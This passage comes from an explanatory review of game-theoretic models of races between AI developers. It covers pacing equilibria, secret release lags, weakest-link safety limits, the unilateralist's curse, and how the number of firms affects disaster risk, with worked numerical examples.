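Each firm's capability, A, grows at a speed between zero and one. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g < 1, whatever the firms do. When the more capable firm is a distance D above the threshold, the hazard is λ₀ + φ(D). The hazard jumps by λ₀ as soon as that firm crosses the threshold, and φ(D) grows with distance at a steady or slowing rate. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

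Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

π_i = e^(αA_i − βA_j)

Here α (alpha) is the effect of a firm's own capability on its profit, and β (beta) is the effect of its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 raises its own profit by 22% and lowers its rival's by 10%. If both advance by 0.1, each earns 11% more. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to go slower than full speed.

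Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with a safety speed of g = 1/2 and a discount rate of r = 3. A firm's value here is its expected discounted profit divided by its current rate of profit. If both firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, each has a value of 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4. If both race forever and the hazard is a constant λ, each has a value of 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), which is 0.345 when λ is 0.9.

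The hazard can change as racing firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing forever worth as much as it is under the true hazard, for firms that start level at the threshold. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance. The effective hazard is 0.9, which the true hazard passes after only 0.28 units of time. Later, higher hazards count for less because firms discount the future and may not survive to face them.

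### Slowing down together and slowing down alone

If both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own slower progress but regains (1 − g)β because its rival is slower too. The net loss is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, which is 1. Avoiding a hazard of 0.9 is therefore worth the loss if both firms slow down, but not if only one does.

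These two costs are the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold, not on how the firms reached those capabilities.

| Effective hazard | Racing in every situation | Permanent pacing from a level start on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Impossible |
| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
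| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff follows from what a firm can guarantee itself by abandoning pacing and racing forever. Its rival can't go faster, so the firm always has the highest capability or shares it. Whatever the rival does, the firm therefore faces the same hazard as if both had raced, and earns at least as much. At a hazard of 0.4, joint racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing is worth 0.4, so each would abandon pacing.

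Below this cutoff, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they are not trapped. Outsiders who would suffer from a disaster may prefer that the firms pace. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only outcome from a level start, even if they can base their speed on everything that has happened so far.

A leader on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races, illustrates the upper cutoff. The leader can pace until the rival draws level, 0.2 units of time later, and then race. At a hazard of 1.2, this is worth 0.322 to the leader, compared with 0.313 for racing from the start, so universal racing is not an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.9, the same delay lowers the leader's value from 0.345 to 0.340, so universal racing survives.

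The range with two equilibria is (1 − g)β wide. It exists because one firm's progress takes profit from the other, and would vanish if β were zero. Within the range, both firms prefer pacing, but the theorem does not predict which equilibrium they will reach.

### Why one firm cannot do it alone

If two firms are level and one slows down, the other sets the frontier and the hazard stays the same. The slower firm loses profit and gains no safety. A leader can lower the hazard by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up, and what it gains depends on what the rival does next. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a lead of 0.1, the possibilities are:

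| Leader's choice | Rival's behaviour after drawing level | Leader's value |
|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | Never draws level | 0.345 |
| Pace | Paces too | 0.370 |
| Pace, then race | Keeps racing | 0.340 |

A leader that tries pacing gains about 7% if the rival follows and loses 1.5% if it doesn't. On these figures, the leader should try pacing if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that the rival will follow. The loss is small because the leader can go back to racing.

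Pacing lasts because neither firm can keep a lead without continuing to race. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a firm that breaks away must race forever or let its rival draw level. Since the rival reacts at once, racing forever gives the firm that breaks away a payoff of 0.345, less than the 0.4 from pacing.

Firms that remember the past can use a more explicit threat, known as a grim trigger. Both pace until either departs from pacing, and then both race forever. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for a wide range of profit functions, provided that each firm values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every level of capability the pair will reach. The arrangement fails if even one firm would later prefer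 a joint race.

Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other will pause to let the threshold catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 above it. If they are further above it, they keep racing, even in the pacing equilibrium, because a long pause gives up growth while the danger from existing systems continues. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, a leader above it may also race a little further before pausing.

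### What a secret head start is worth

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between AI companies' internal and released systems as a lag, L, between building a capability and releasing it. In their model, rivals see a capability only when it is released, and the capability creates neither profit nor risk until then.

A firm that secretly starts racing releases its first unexpectedly strong system after L units of time. Its rival then starts racing too, but takes another L to release its own faster systems. By then the first firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating rises from 0.345 with no lag to 0.395 when L is 0.5 and 0.410 when L is 1. Pacing is worth 0.4 whatever the lag, so it can last only if L is 0.61 or less.

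At a lag of 0.61, the cheating firm's profit is 84% higher than under pacing by the time the rival's faster systems arrive. The firm also runs a 42% risk of disaster between its first faster release and that date. The rival can still respond by racing, but too late to take away the lead.

The same calculation for other constant hazards gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
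|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the hazard is 1 or more, a firm whose rival is going slowly prefers to go slowly too, even if the rival would never find out that it had raced. When the hazard is below 0.5, no amount of openness between the firms is enough to make them slow down.

The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If it is a decade, a hazard of 0.9 means about 9% a year, and the longest lag that allows pacing is about six years. If every rate in the model were ten times as high, the longest lag would be about seven months. Faster technological progress therefore requires faster disclosure. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased systems could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might benefit from committing to such an evaluator. Prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee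 it, since joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

### When greater danger deters

In the theorem, more danger favours restraint, whereas Tan finds that the size of a shared disaster does not affect the decision to deploy first. Part of Tan's logic also applies in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm is level with a rival that is certain to race, it faces the same hazard at any speed, so it does best to race however great the danger is.

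The two models differ on whether the rival is certain to race. In Tan's model, each side expects the other to press on. The first deployment ends the game, and nobody can reverse it or respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival races only if it prefers to from its current position. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other becomes the leader, and at a high enough hazard the leader has its own reason to slow down.

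A firm gives up less by stopping if it can restart later, but danger can deter firms even when they can't restart. In *Racing to Ruin*, the other model by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is permanent, and danger still limits how far firms go. Each firm knows that its rival will see it stop and that, past a certain point, a rival left on its own will also prefer to stop. When firms learn of each other's decisions very slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then eventually certain. When detection is faster but still imperfect, each firm prefers to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. Shared danger can therefore restrain firms if they can respond to each other before any of them takes the decisive risk.

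So far, AI developers have put out many releases that competitors can see and respond to, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better. If a later system would give its owner a decisive advantage, the decision to deploy it would be closer to Tan's model. Tan expects verification to slow the race during development but warns that this final "breakout" stage could be unstable. Firms might therefore develop AI cautiously for years and still rush to deploy the decisive system.

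### Restraint in a single choice

Danger can also deter players from accelerating in a game where neither can respond to the other, if each expects the other to hold back. One example is the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues, in which the countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to develop it gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival.

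A country that accelerates alone raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c exceeds this gain, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16.

| Choices | Shared loss c = 10 | Shared loss c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
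| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. When c is 30, it does better to keep to the baseline if its rival does, by 60 to 46. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is still better by 16, because the shared loss cancels out of that comparison, as it does in Tan's model. Both countries accelerating therefore remains an equilibrium, however large the loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard does rule out universal racing, because a leader's caution reduces the danger even while its rival races.

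*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar calculation, assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the chance of disaster passes 10%. The author thinks the hard part of any agreement above that threshold is verification and assurance, because neither side would want to break the agreement while it trusted the other to comply. In the discussion below the essay, the author adds that pausing could become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk if a loser's AI could also cause the disaster.

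### Repeating the choice until AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Let p be the chance that this does not happen in a given round, and suppose the countries earn the same interim returns at either speed. If both use a grim trigger, they can hold back as long as

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that cheats improves its odds only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. But the shared loss is certain to come eventually, because both countries accelerate once the rival responds. With the numbers above and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint is possible if c exceeds 1.6, compared with 16 in the single choice. At c = 10, restraint is possible as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 62.5%.

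A round here is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. When detection is slow, rounds are longer and AGI is more likely to arrive within one, which weakens restraint much as a release lag does. Higher returns from accelerating before AGI arrives would also make restraint harder.

Repeated play doesn't encourage cooperation in every model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which each sabotages the other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. But Root finds that conditions for cooperation could arise once the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

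### How far the pacing result reaches

Fudenberg and Koh's result applies to two firms with the same top speed. A firm that breaks away from pacing is guaranteed the value of joint racing only because its rival can't overtake it. It would not have that guarantee against a faster rival.

Neither firm can buy safety progress in the model, even though its speed, g, matters a great deal. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. If a firm could pay for faster safety research, it would be supplying a public good, so it might spend too little. Faster safety progress also does not always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to distance, universal racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

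In the model, the threshold also rises as fast during a pause as at any other time. If researchers can learn to make powerful systems safe only by studying them, a pause would achieve less than the model implies.

In the main model, each firm always sees the other's capability and knows exactly where the threshold is and how fast the hazard grows above it. The version with a release lag relaxes only the first assumption, and it treats unreleased systems as harmless. Real companies would have to agree on where the threshold is before they could distinguish pacing from racing.

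## Whether the outcome needs a reckless firm

The firms in most of these models know how dangerous their technology is and would rather avoid a disaster. Recklessness would be a simpler explanation for a dangerous race. Whether a race model needs a reckless firm depends partly on which of at least four meanings of "reckless" is used.

### Four kinds of recklessness

A firm may care little about disaster, underestimate its probability or place an unusually high value on winning. It may also have too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. A company worth $1 billion that risks causing $50 billion of damage can lose at most $1 billion, so it has no more reason to prevent that accident than one that would cause $1 billion of damage. This can be true even if its managers are cautious and their forecasts are accurate. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and liability is a limited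 remedy in its case.

A person can have one of these faults without the others. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) describes how the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reacted when he heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending humanity. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued because calculations put the risk slightly lower.

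Compton cared about avoiding disaster, and there were risks he would not take to win. If he was reckless, it was in trusting the calculation. Polborn doubts that anyone could know the risk so precisely, since the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. In an early hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as the designers had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient of the fuel was nearly inert.

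### Careful firms in a bad position

The three companies in Gan's model are identical and well informed, yet their race leads to a 75% risk, compared with 6% under a common rule. They ignore harm to outsiders, as a judgment-proof firm does, but this can't explain the gap because the common rule also leaves out that harm.

The gap exists because speed helps a company win the prize, part of the loss from a disaster falls on its rivals, and no binding agreement holds all the companies to a slower pace. Such an agreement would close the gap without changing what any company wants or believes.

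### The loosest limits set the risk

Polborn's model allows firms to differ in how much they value winning. Each firm develops its own version of a technology and chooses x, a measure of how loosely it restricts that version. For AI, x could be how much a system may do on its own. A higher x makes a firm's version more competitive, but if x exceeds a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a disaster for every firm. F(x) is the probability that x exceeds that level. A single firm can cause the disaster, so the risk to everyone depends only on the highest x any firm chooses.

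If there is no disaster, firm i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α)

where α (alpha) is decisiveness and N is the number of firms.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If several landowners each build a section of a flood wall, the lowest section determines how much protection they all get. Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that people supply such goods more fully than ordinary public goods, because an owner who builds a lower section than the neighbours loses protection too. Polborn is less hopeful about a race, because a firm that loosens its limits also gains an advantage over its rivals.

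In any equilibrium in which firms don't randomise, they all choose the same limits. A firm with tighter limits than its rival can improve its chance of winning, without adding any risk, by loosening them to the rival's level. So it matches the rival, even if it fears disaster much more than the rival does.

Shared limits last only if no firm wants to exceed them. The firm with the most to gain from exceeding them is the one that values winning most relative to what it would lose in a disaster. If that firm is willing to keep to the limits, so are all the others, so the other firms' preferences don't affect which limits can last. Polborn calls this firm the "most reckless player", although it may value winning far less than avoiding a disaster.

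### A prize worth a tenth of the loss

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10, and a disaster would cost each of them 100. The risk of disaster is zero up to x = 0.2 and 0.5(x − 0.2) above that, reaching 40% at the maximum, x = 1.

If both firms choose 0.2, each expects a payoff of 5. At a decisiveness of 20, a firm that loosens its limits to 0.21 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% and adds half a percentage point of risk. Its expected payoff rises to 6.7 and its rival's falls to 2.2, so the safe limits don't last.

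Suppose both firms are at x and one considers loosening its limits by another 1%. At this decisiveness, its chance of winning rises by five percentage points, which is worth 0.5 if there is no disaster. The risk rises by 0.5x percentage points, and a disaster would cost the firm 105, the loss of 100 plus the 5 it expected to win. At x = 0.71, the expected gain and the expected cost are both 0.37, so neither firm goes further. The risk is then 25.5%.

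Polborn's general condition for limits to last is

((N − 1)/N²) × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ xF′(x)/(1 − F(x))

where π is the ratio of prize to loss for the firm that values winning most. The right-hand side, the survival elasticity, is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding disaster when limits become 1% looser. For the two firms in the example, the condition gives these results:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with limits 5% looser than the rival's | Safest equilibrium x | Risk of disaster |
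|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 55% | 0.20 | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 0.23 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| 20 | 73% | 0.71 | 25.5% |
| 35 | 85% | 1.00 | 40% |

Neither firm is reckless in any of the four senses. Both know the risk, and each would lose ten times as much in a disaster as it would gain by winning. Yet at a decisiveness of 10 or more, they take risks that give each of them a negative expected payoff.

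The table shows only the safest equilibria. Any looser shared limits, up to the maximum, are also an equilibrium. If a firm's rival chooses x = 1, the risk is 40% whatever the firm does, so tighter limits would only reduce its chance of winning. This is true even when decisiveness is low enough for the firms to avoid all risk. Hirshleifer thought that people in weakest-link problems would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, but a firm in this race chooses the limits of that equilibrium only if it expects its rival to do the same.

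A binding promise by just one firm could remove the risk. Polborn suggests that firms choosing in turn would reach the safest of the simultaneous-choice equilibria, but at a decisiveness of 20 the first firm can do much better. If it commits to x = 0.17, its rival's best response is 0.2, and there is no risk. The first firm then wins only about 4% of the time, but its expected payoff is 0.4, compared with −22 when both firms choose 0.71. The promise has to be irrevocable because, once the rival has settled on 0.2, the first firm would want to raise its own x to match.

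Two rivals are the worst case in Polborn's model, provided that the firm most eager to win values the prize no more than avoiding the loss from a disaster. With more rivals, a firm that slightly loosens its limits is less likely to change who wins. Each firm still loses the full 100 in a disaster, although the expected prize it would also lose is smaller.

Adding rivals reduces risk less than Polborn's condition implies, because the condition tests only small changes in x. With ten firms and a decisiveness of 20, the condition gives a risk of 6.6%, but a firm could then gain by making its limits 10% looser. When firms can also make large changes, the safest equilibrium carries a risk of about 24% with three firms and 18% with ten.

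### One eager or optimistic firm

Two firms that each value the prize at only 1 could avoid all risk at a decisiveness of 20. But if firm 1 values the prize at 1 and its rival values it at 10, firm 1 chooses 0.71, and the risk is 25.5%, the same as between two eager firms.

Only the ratio of prize to loss matters in this model, so caring half as much about disaster has the same effect as valuing the prize twice as highly or having only enough assets to bear half the loss. At a decisiveness of 10, one firm with any of these traits raises the risk in the safest equilibrium from 11.2% to 24.4%. One firm that believes the risk is half its true level raises it to 30.4%. Two firms that are not reckless in any of these ways would also reach 24.4% if decisiveness rose from 10 to about 19.

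A group may contain an over-optimistic member even if nobody is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. All want only the common good, and each independently estimates the action's value. The estimates are right on average, but any one may be too high or too low.

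Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16% chance (p) of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With N agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50% for four agents and 82% for ten. Since one agent is enough, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, but one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm, and rabbits became one of the country's most hated pests.

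An agent can correct for the curse by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one example, an agent should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. The opposite problem can arise when an initiative needs everyone's consent. A pause that every developer must accept could fail because one of them mistakenly thinks it harmful.

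Sharing evidence could remove the curse if it led the agents to agree, but it would not stop the race in Polborn's example, because the firms there already agree on the risk.

### Racing because disaster is frightening

A firm may also race because it fears disaster and thinks its own technology is safer than its rival's, as in one version of Tan's model. Deploying first then brings an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the firm's estimates of each technology's chance of being safe, so it would be zero for a firm that didn't care about disaster.

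A would-be saviour races because it thinks it matters who goes first. This is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, though Tan describes it that way, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it.

Even if the firm is right about this, hurrying may not make anyone safer. In Tan's model, the probability that a technology is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ (tau) is the time spent on safety research and λ (lambda) is the speed of learning. If a technology is 80% likely to be safe after ten months of research, cutting the research by 14%, to 8.6 months, lowers that probability to 75%. A firm that made this cut to get ahead of a rival whose technology is 75% likely to be safe would lose its whole safety advantage.

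Firms may also race because each suspects the other of being reckless. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever the payoffs. Two rational firms would both like to stop immediately, but each learns only after a delay whether the other has stopped. A firm that stops while its rival continues loses profit and is still exposed to disaster.

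In one of their numerical examples, the hazard is 1, progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.5, and news that a rival has stopped takes two units of time on average. Their formulas then give three ranges:

| Each firm's belief that its rival is rational | Outcome between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop immediately or race until disaster |
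| Above 17% | They can still stop immediately, and the chance that they race until disaster has an upper limit that falls as trust rises |

When each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, that upper limit is about 4%. The danger in this example is so great that even a small chance of a rational rival makes stopping worthwhile, so firms would have to be very suspicious to rule it out. With a hazard of 0.55, only slightly above the rate at which progress raises profit, two rational firms would always race to disaster if each thought the other was less than 44% likely to be rational. Suspicion of recklessness can therefore cause a disaster even when neither firm is reckless.

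### The case for beliefs and character

These models show that a race can be dangerous even if no firm is reckless, but they do not show that the race is why real developers hurry. Developers' conduct may depend more on their leaders' beliefs and character than on the structure of the race. In Gan's calibration, companies hurry even without a race if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is only 10%. If the leaders of AI companies think the risk is that low, that belief alone may explain why their companies hurry.

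Beliefs also matter when a race has several equilibria. In Polborn's example, the same two firms could end up anywhere between the safest limits and a 40% risk, depending on what each expects of the other. The Manhattan Project provides some historical support too, since it kept taking risks after its leaders knew that Germany would not get the bomb first.

Some evidence supports the view that the structure of the race, rather than a reckless firm, leads to too little safety. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace if their competitors also slowed down. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Leaders caught in a race would say this, but saying it doesn't commit them to anything, so a leader with no intention of slowing down could say it too.

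*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which participants' measured taste for risk did not predict whether they chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. However, these patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the data failed to support the planned hypotheses. Participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, which may reflect character. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would be without one.

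Events inside companies often have more than one plausible explanation. Tan cites OpenAI's closure in May 2024 of its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of highly capable AI, as evidence that competition makes safety too expensive. But leaders who thought the risk was small could have made the same decision. Similarly, in Polborn's formula, limits are looser when the contest is more decisive and when the competitors are more eager to win, so it is impossible to tell from the limits alone which factor is responsible.

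Better evidence would come from cases in which the rivalry changes and the people stay the same, or the reverse.

| Change | If structure matters more | If beliefs and character matter more |
|---|---|---|
| A close rival drops out | The remaining firm becomes more careful | It carries on as before |
| A firm replaces its leaders but has the same rivals | Its conduct hardly changes | Its conduct changes |
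| Rivals pool their evidence and agree on the risk | They continue to race | The firms that were too optimistic slow down |
| A government offers an enforceable limit on every firm | Firms support it | Firms that see little danger oppose it |

The last test is the least reliable, because a firm that feels trapped might still oppose a limit that protected a rival's lead. Firms' private risk estimates would help more. A firm that expects a high risk and still hurries is probably responding to competition or to the size of the prize, while one that truly expects a low risk might hurry even without a rival.

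Competition can also shape the beliefs and character of a firm's leaders and staff. Investors who want to win a decisive race may prefer optimistic leaders, and people who think the danger is high may leave or never join. If a firm replaced an over-optimistic leader, it might slow down only until investors demanded another optimist.

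## How the number of firms changes the danger

Most of the races described so far have two or three contestants, and models differ on what happens with more. In the patent races, extra firms made the invention arrive sooner, although each firm might speed up or slow down depending on when it paid for its research. When the technology is dangerous, every extra rival adds to the risk in some models, but in Polborn's model of loosened limits, two is the worst number of rivals. Polborn also co-wrote one of the main papers that reach the opposite conclusion, so the disagreement comes from different assumptions rather than rival schools.

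### Dividing one pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes a disaster less likely. In the model, when the same industry resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

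The following example is not from the paper and uses invented numbers, but it reproduces the paper's main results. An industry has 12 units of resources, divided equally among its firms. Each unit spent on speed adds 5% a year to the hazard rate of success, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. The first success ends the race. If the winner has put a share φ (phi) of its resources into speed, the probability of disaster, p, is φ/2, so it ranges from zero if the winner spent everything on safety to 50% if it spent everything on speed. The winner gets V = 100 if AGI is safe, and every firm loses D = 50 if there is a disaster.

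As in a patent race, a firm that succeeds gives up its place in the race, which is worth W. A firm chooses its share of speed so that

(1 − p)V − pD − W = p(V + D)

The left side is what success adds to the firm's position. The right side is the cost of the extra danger that comes with more speed. Solving the condition for different numbers of equal firms gives these results:

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Probability that AGI causes a disaster | Expected wait for AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives |
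|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 13% | 6.4 years | 80 |
| 2 | 53% | 27% | 3.1 years | 23 |
| 4 | 67% | 33% | 2.5 years | 0 |
| 6 | 71% | 35% | 2.4 years | −7 |
| 8 | 73% | 36% | 2.3 years | −10 |

The last column is a firm's expected payoff before it knows who has won.

A success today replaces one that would otherwise have come later. A single firm would have had that later success itself, so hurrying only brings the date forward. With two firms, the later success would have gone to the rival half the time, and with eight firms, it would have gone to a rival seven times out of eight. As the number of firms grows, more of the reward for speed therefore comes from business stealing, which means taking successes that rivals would otherwise have had.

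### Racing at an expected loss

With more than four firms in the example, each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives than if nobody had built it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this begins the critical market size. Firms still race in markets above this size, although they expect to gain from AGI only in smaller ones.

Firms still race because a firm that stays out suffers the disaster anyway. Wioletta Dziuda gives this explanation in an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm may therefore as well take part and hope to win.

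The example with six firms illustrates her argument. When AGI arrives, the winner expects a payoff of 47, after allowing for the 35% risk, and each loser expects −18. Each firm has a one-in-six chance of winning, so its average payoff is −7, or −6.2 after discounting for the wait. If it dropped out and the other five carried on as before, it would expect −15.5. All six would prefer that nobody raced, but each does better by racing than by leaving the race to the others. Tan's two firms race at a loss for a similar reason, since neither can escape a disaster by letting the other go first.

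In this example the critical size is 2 + V/D, which is four because the prize is twice the loss. It would be three if the loss equaled the prize, and 2.1 if the loss were ten times the prize, in which case three firms would be racing at an expected loss. The exact formula assumes that risk rises in proportion to the share spent on speed. The critical size reflects only the firms' own payoffs, so it does not identify the social optimum.

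### When extra resources make firms safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but raises the probability of disaster on one side of the critical market size and lowers it on the other. The table shows this for the example, with separate changes to the number of firms and to each firm's resources.

| Number of firms | Probability of disaster with 1 unit per firm | Probability of disaster with 6 units per firm |
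|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 26.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 36.2% | 36.7% |

The reason is W, the value of a firm's place in the race. With two firms, the arrival of AGI is good on average, so W rises from 11 to 20 when more resources bring AGI closer. A firm that succeeds gives up its place in the race, so a higher W gives it less reason to hurry, and it puts a larger share of its resources into safety.

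With eight firms, the arrival of AGI causes a loss on average. More resources bring that loss sooner, so W falls from −8.6 to −10.2. Staying in the race becomes less attractive, which gives a firm more reason to end it by winning. With exactly four firms, W is zero however large the firms are, and extra resources don't affect the risk.

The change of sign matters for proposals to limit computing power. UChicago Harris reports that in a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can spend on both aims. In the example, extra resources do little harm above the critical size, half a percentage point for eight firms. Their main effect there is to shorten the expected wait from about three and a half years to seven months.

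### Companies that bring their own computing power

Dividing a fixed pool of resources is a natural way to think about a merger or a break-up, but a new company with new investors may add to the industry's resources. In Gan's model, each company has its own computing power, and adding a company takes nothing from the others. Gan's main version holds the industry's total hazard fixed for any given speed, so each of N companies contributes one Nth of it.

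| Number of companies | Lowest V at which a month's delay is worthwhile | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With more companies in the race, each demands a larger reduction in hazard before it will wait a month. Most of the increase comes from the contest, whose contribution rises from 4.5% to 9.6% a month as each company gains more rivals from which to take the prize. A small part comes from the hazard externality. A fifth company would change nothing, because research is already at its upper limit of 95%.

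Holding total hazard fixed oddly implies that if a fourth company enters and nobody changes speed, the first three each become a quarter less dangerous. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives and does not present it as an estimate of how much danger a real entrant would add.

A second version fixes each company's own hazard at the level it has in a three-company industry. A company then accepts a month's delay when

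V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB)

The first term no longer depends on N, because a company's own contribution to the danger stays the same when others enter. The second term, the contest part, is highest with three companies. The required V is 7.5% with two companies, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five.

Five companies therefore race at the same speed as two, so together they create two and a half times the cumulative hazard. Under the best common rule, a larger industry would go more slowly. Given Gan's assumptions, that rule would require V to be at least 3r/N, which falls from about 0.38% for two companies to 0.15% for five. Gan finds that total risk rises with every company added, from one to five, in the calibrated cases, but does not prove that it always must.

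### Why two or three can be the worst number

Gan's second version and Polborn's model look very different, but their formulas for the pressure to hurry are the same apart from a constant. Let q be the prize divided by the stake, which is what a firm would keep by surviving without winning. In both models the pressure is proportional to

(N − 1)q / (N(N + q))

In both models, an extra rival makes a small gain in speed less likely to decide the winner, but it also reduces the expected prize each firm would lose in a disaster. The second effect can outweigh the first when the prize is large.

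The table sets the pressure with two rivals at 100.

| Prize divided by stake | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 77 | 66 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 111 | 107 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 121 | 125 | 123 |

Polborn's result that the danger peaks with two companies applies to the first two rows. At Gan's ratio of three, it peaks with three companies, and at a ratio of eight it would peak with four. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, so the models don't establish either two or three as the most dangerous number of companies.

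The same pressure leads to different levels of total risk because the two models combine the firms' risks differently. In Polborn's model, total risk depends only on the loosest limits, so it falls if each firm becomes a little stricter, however many firms there are. In Gan's second version, the firms' risks add up, and the risk from additional firms outweighs the greater restraint of each.

How much the number of firms changes the danger depends partly on whether their technologies share the same flaws. In Polborn's model, all firms face the same unknown threshold, so a second firm with the same limits adds no danger. Suppose each firm's technology has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If all the technologies have the same flaw, the overall risk is 25% for any number of firms. If their flaws are independent, the risk is 44% with two firms and 68% with four. Choi and colleagues expect AI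 risks to be correlated, which favours Polborn's assumption. But a mistake in one company's training or security can cause a disaster that its rivals would have avoided.

### When only the winner's safety counts

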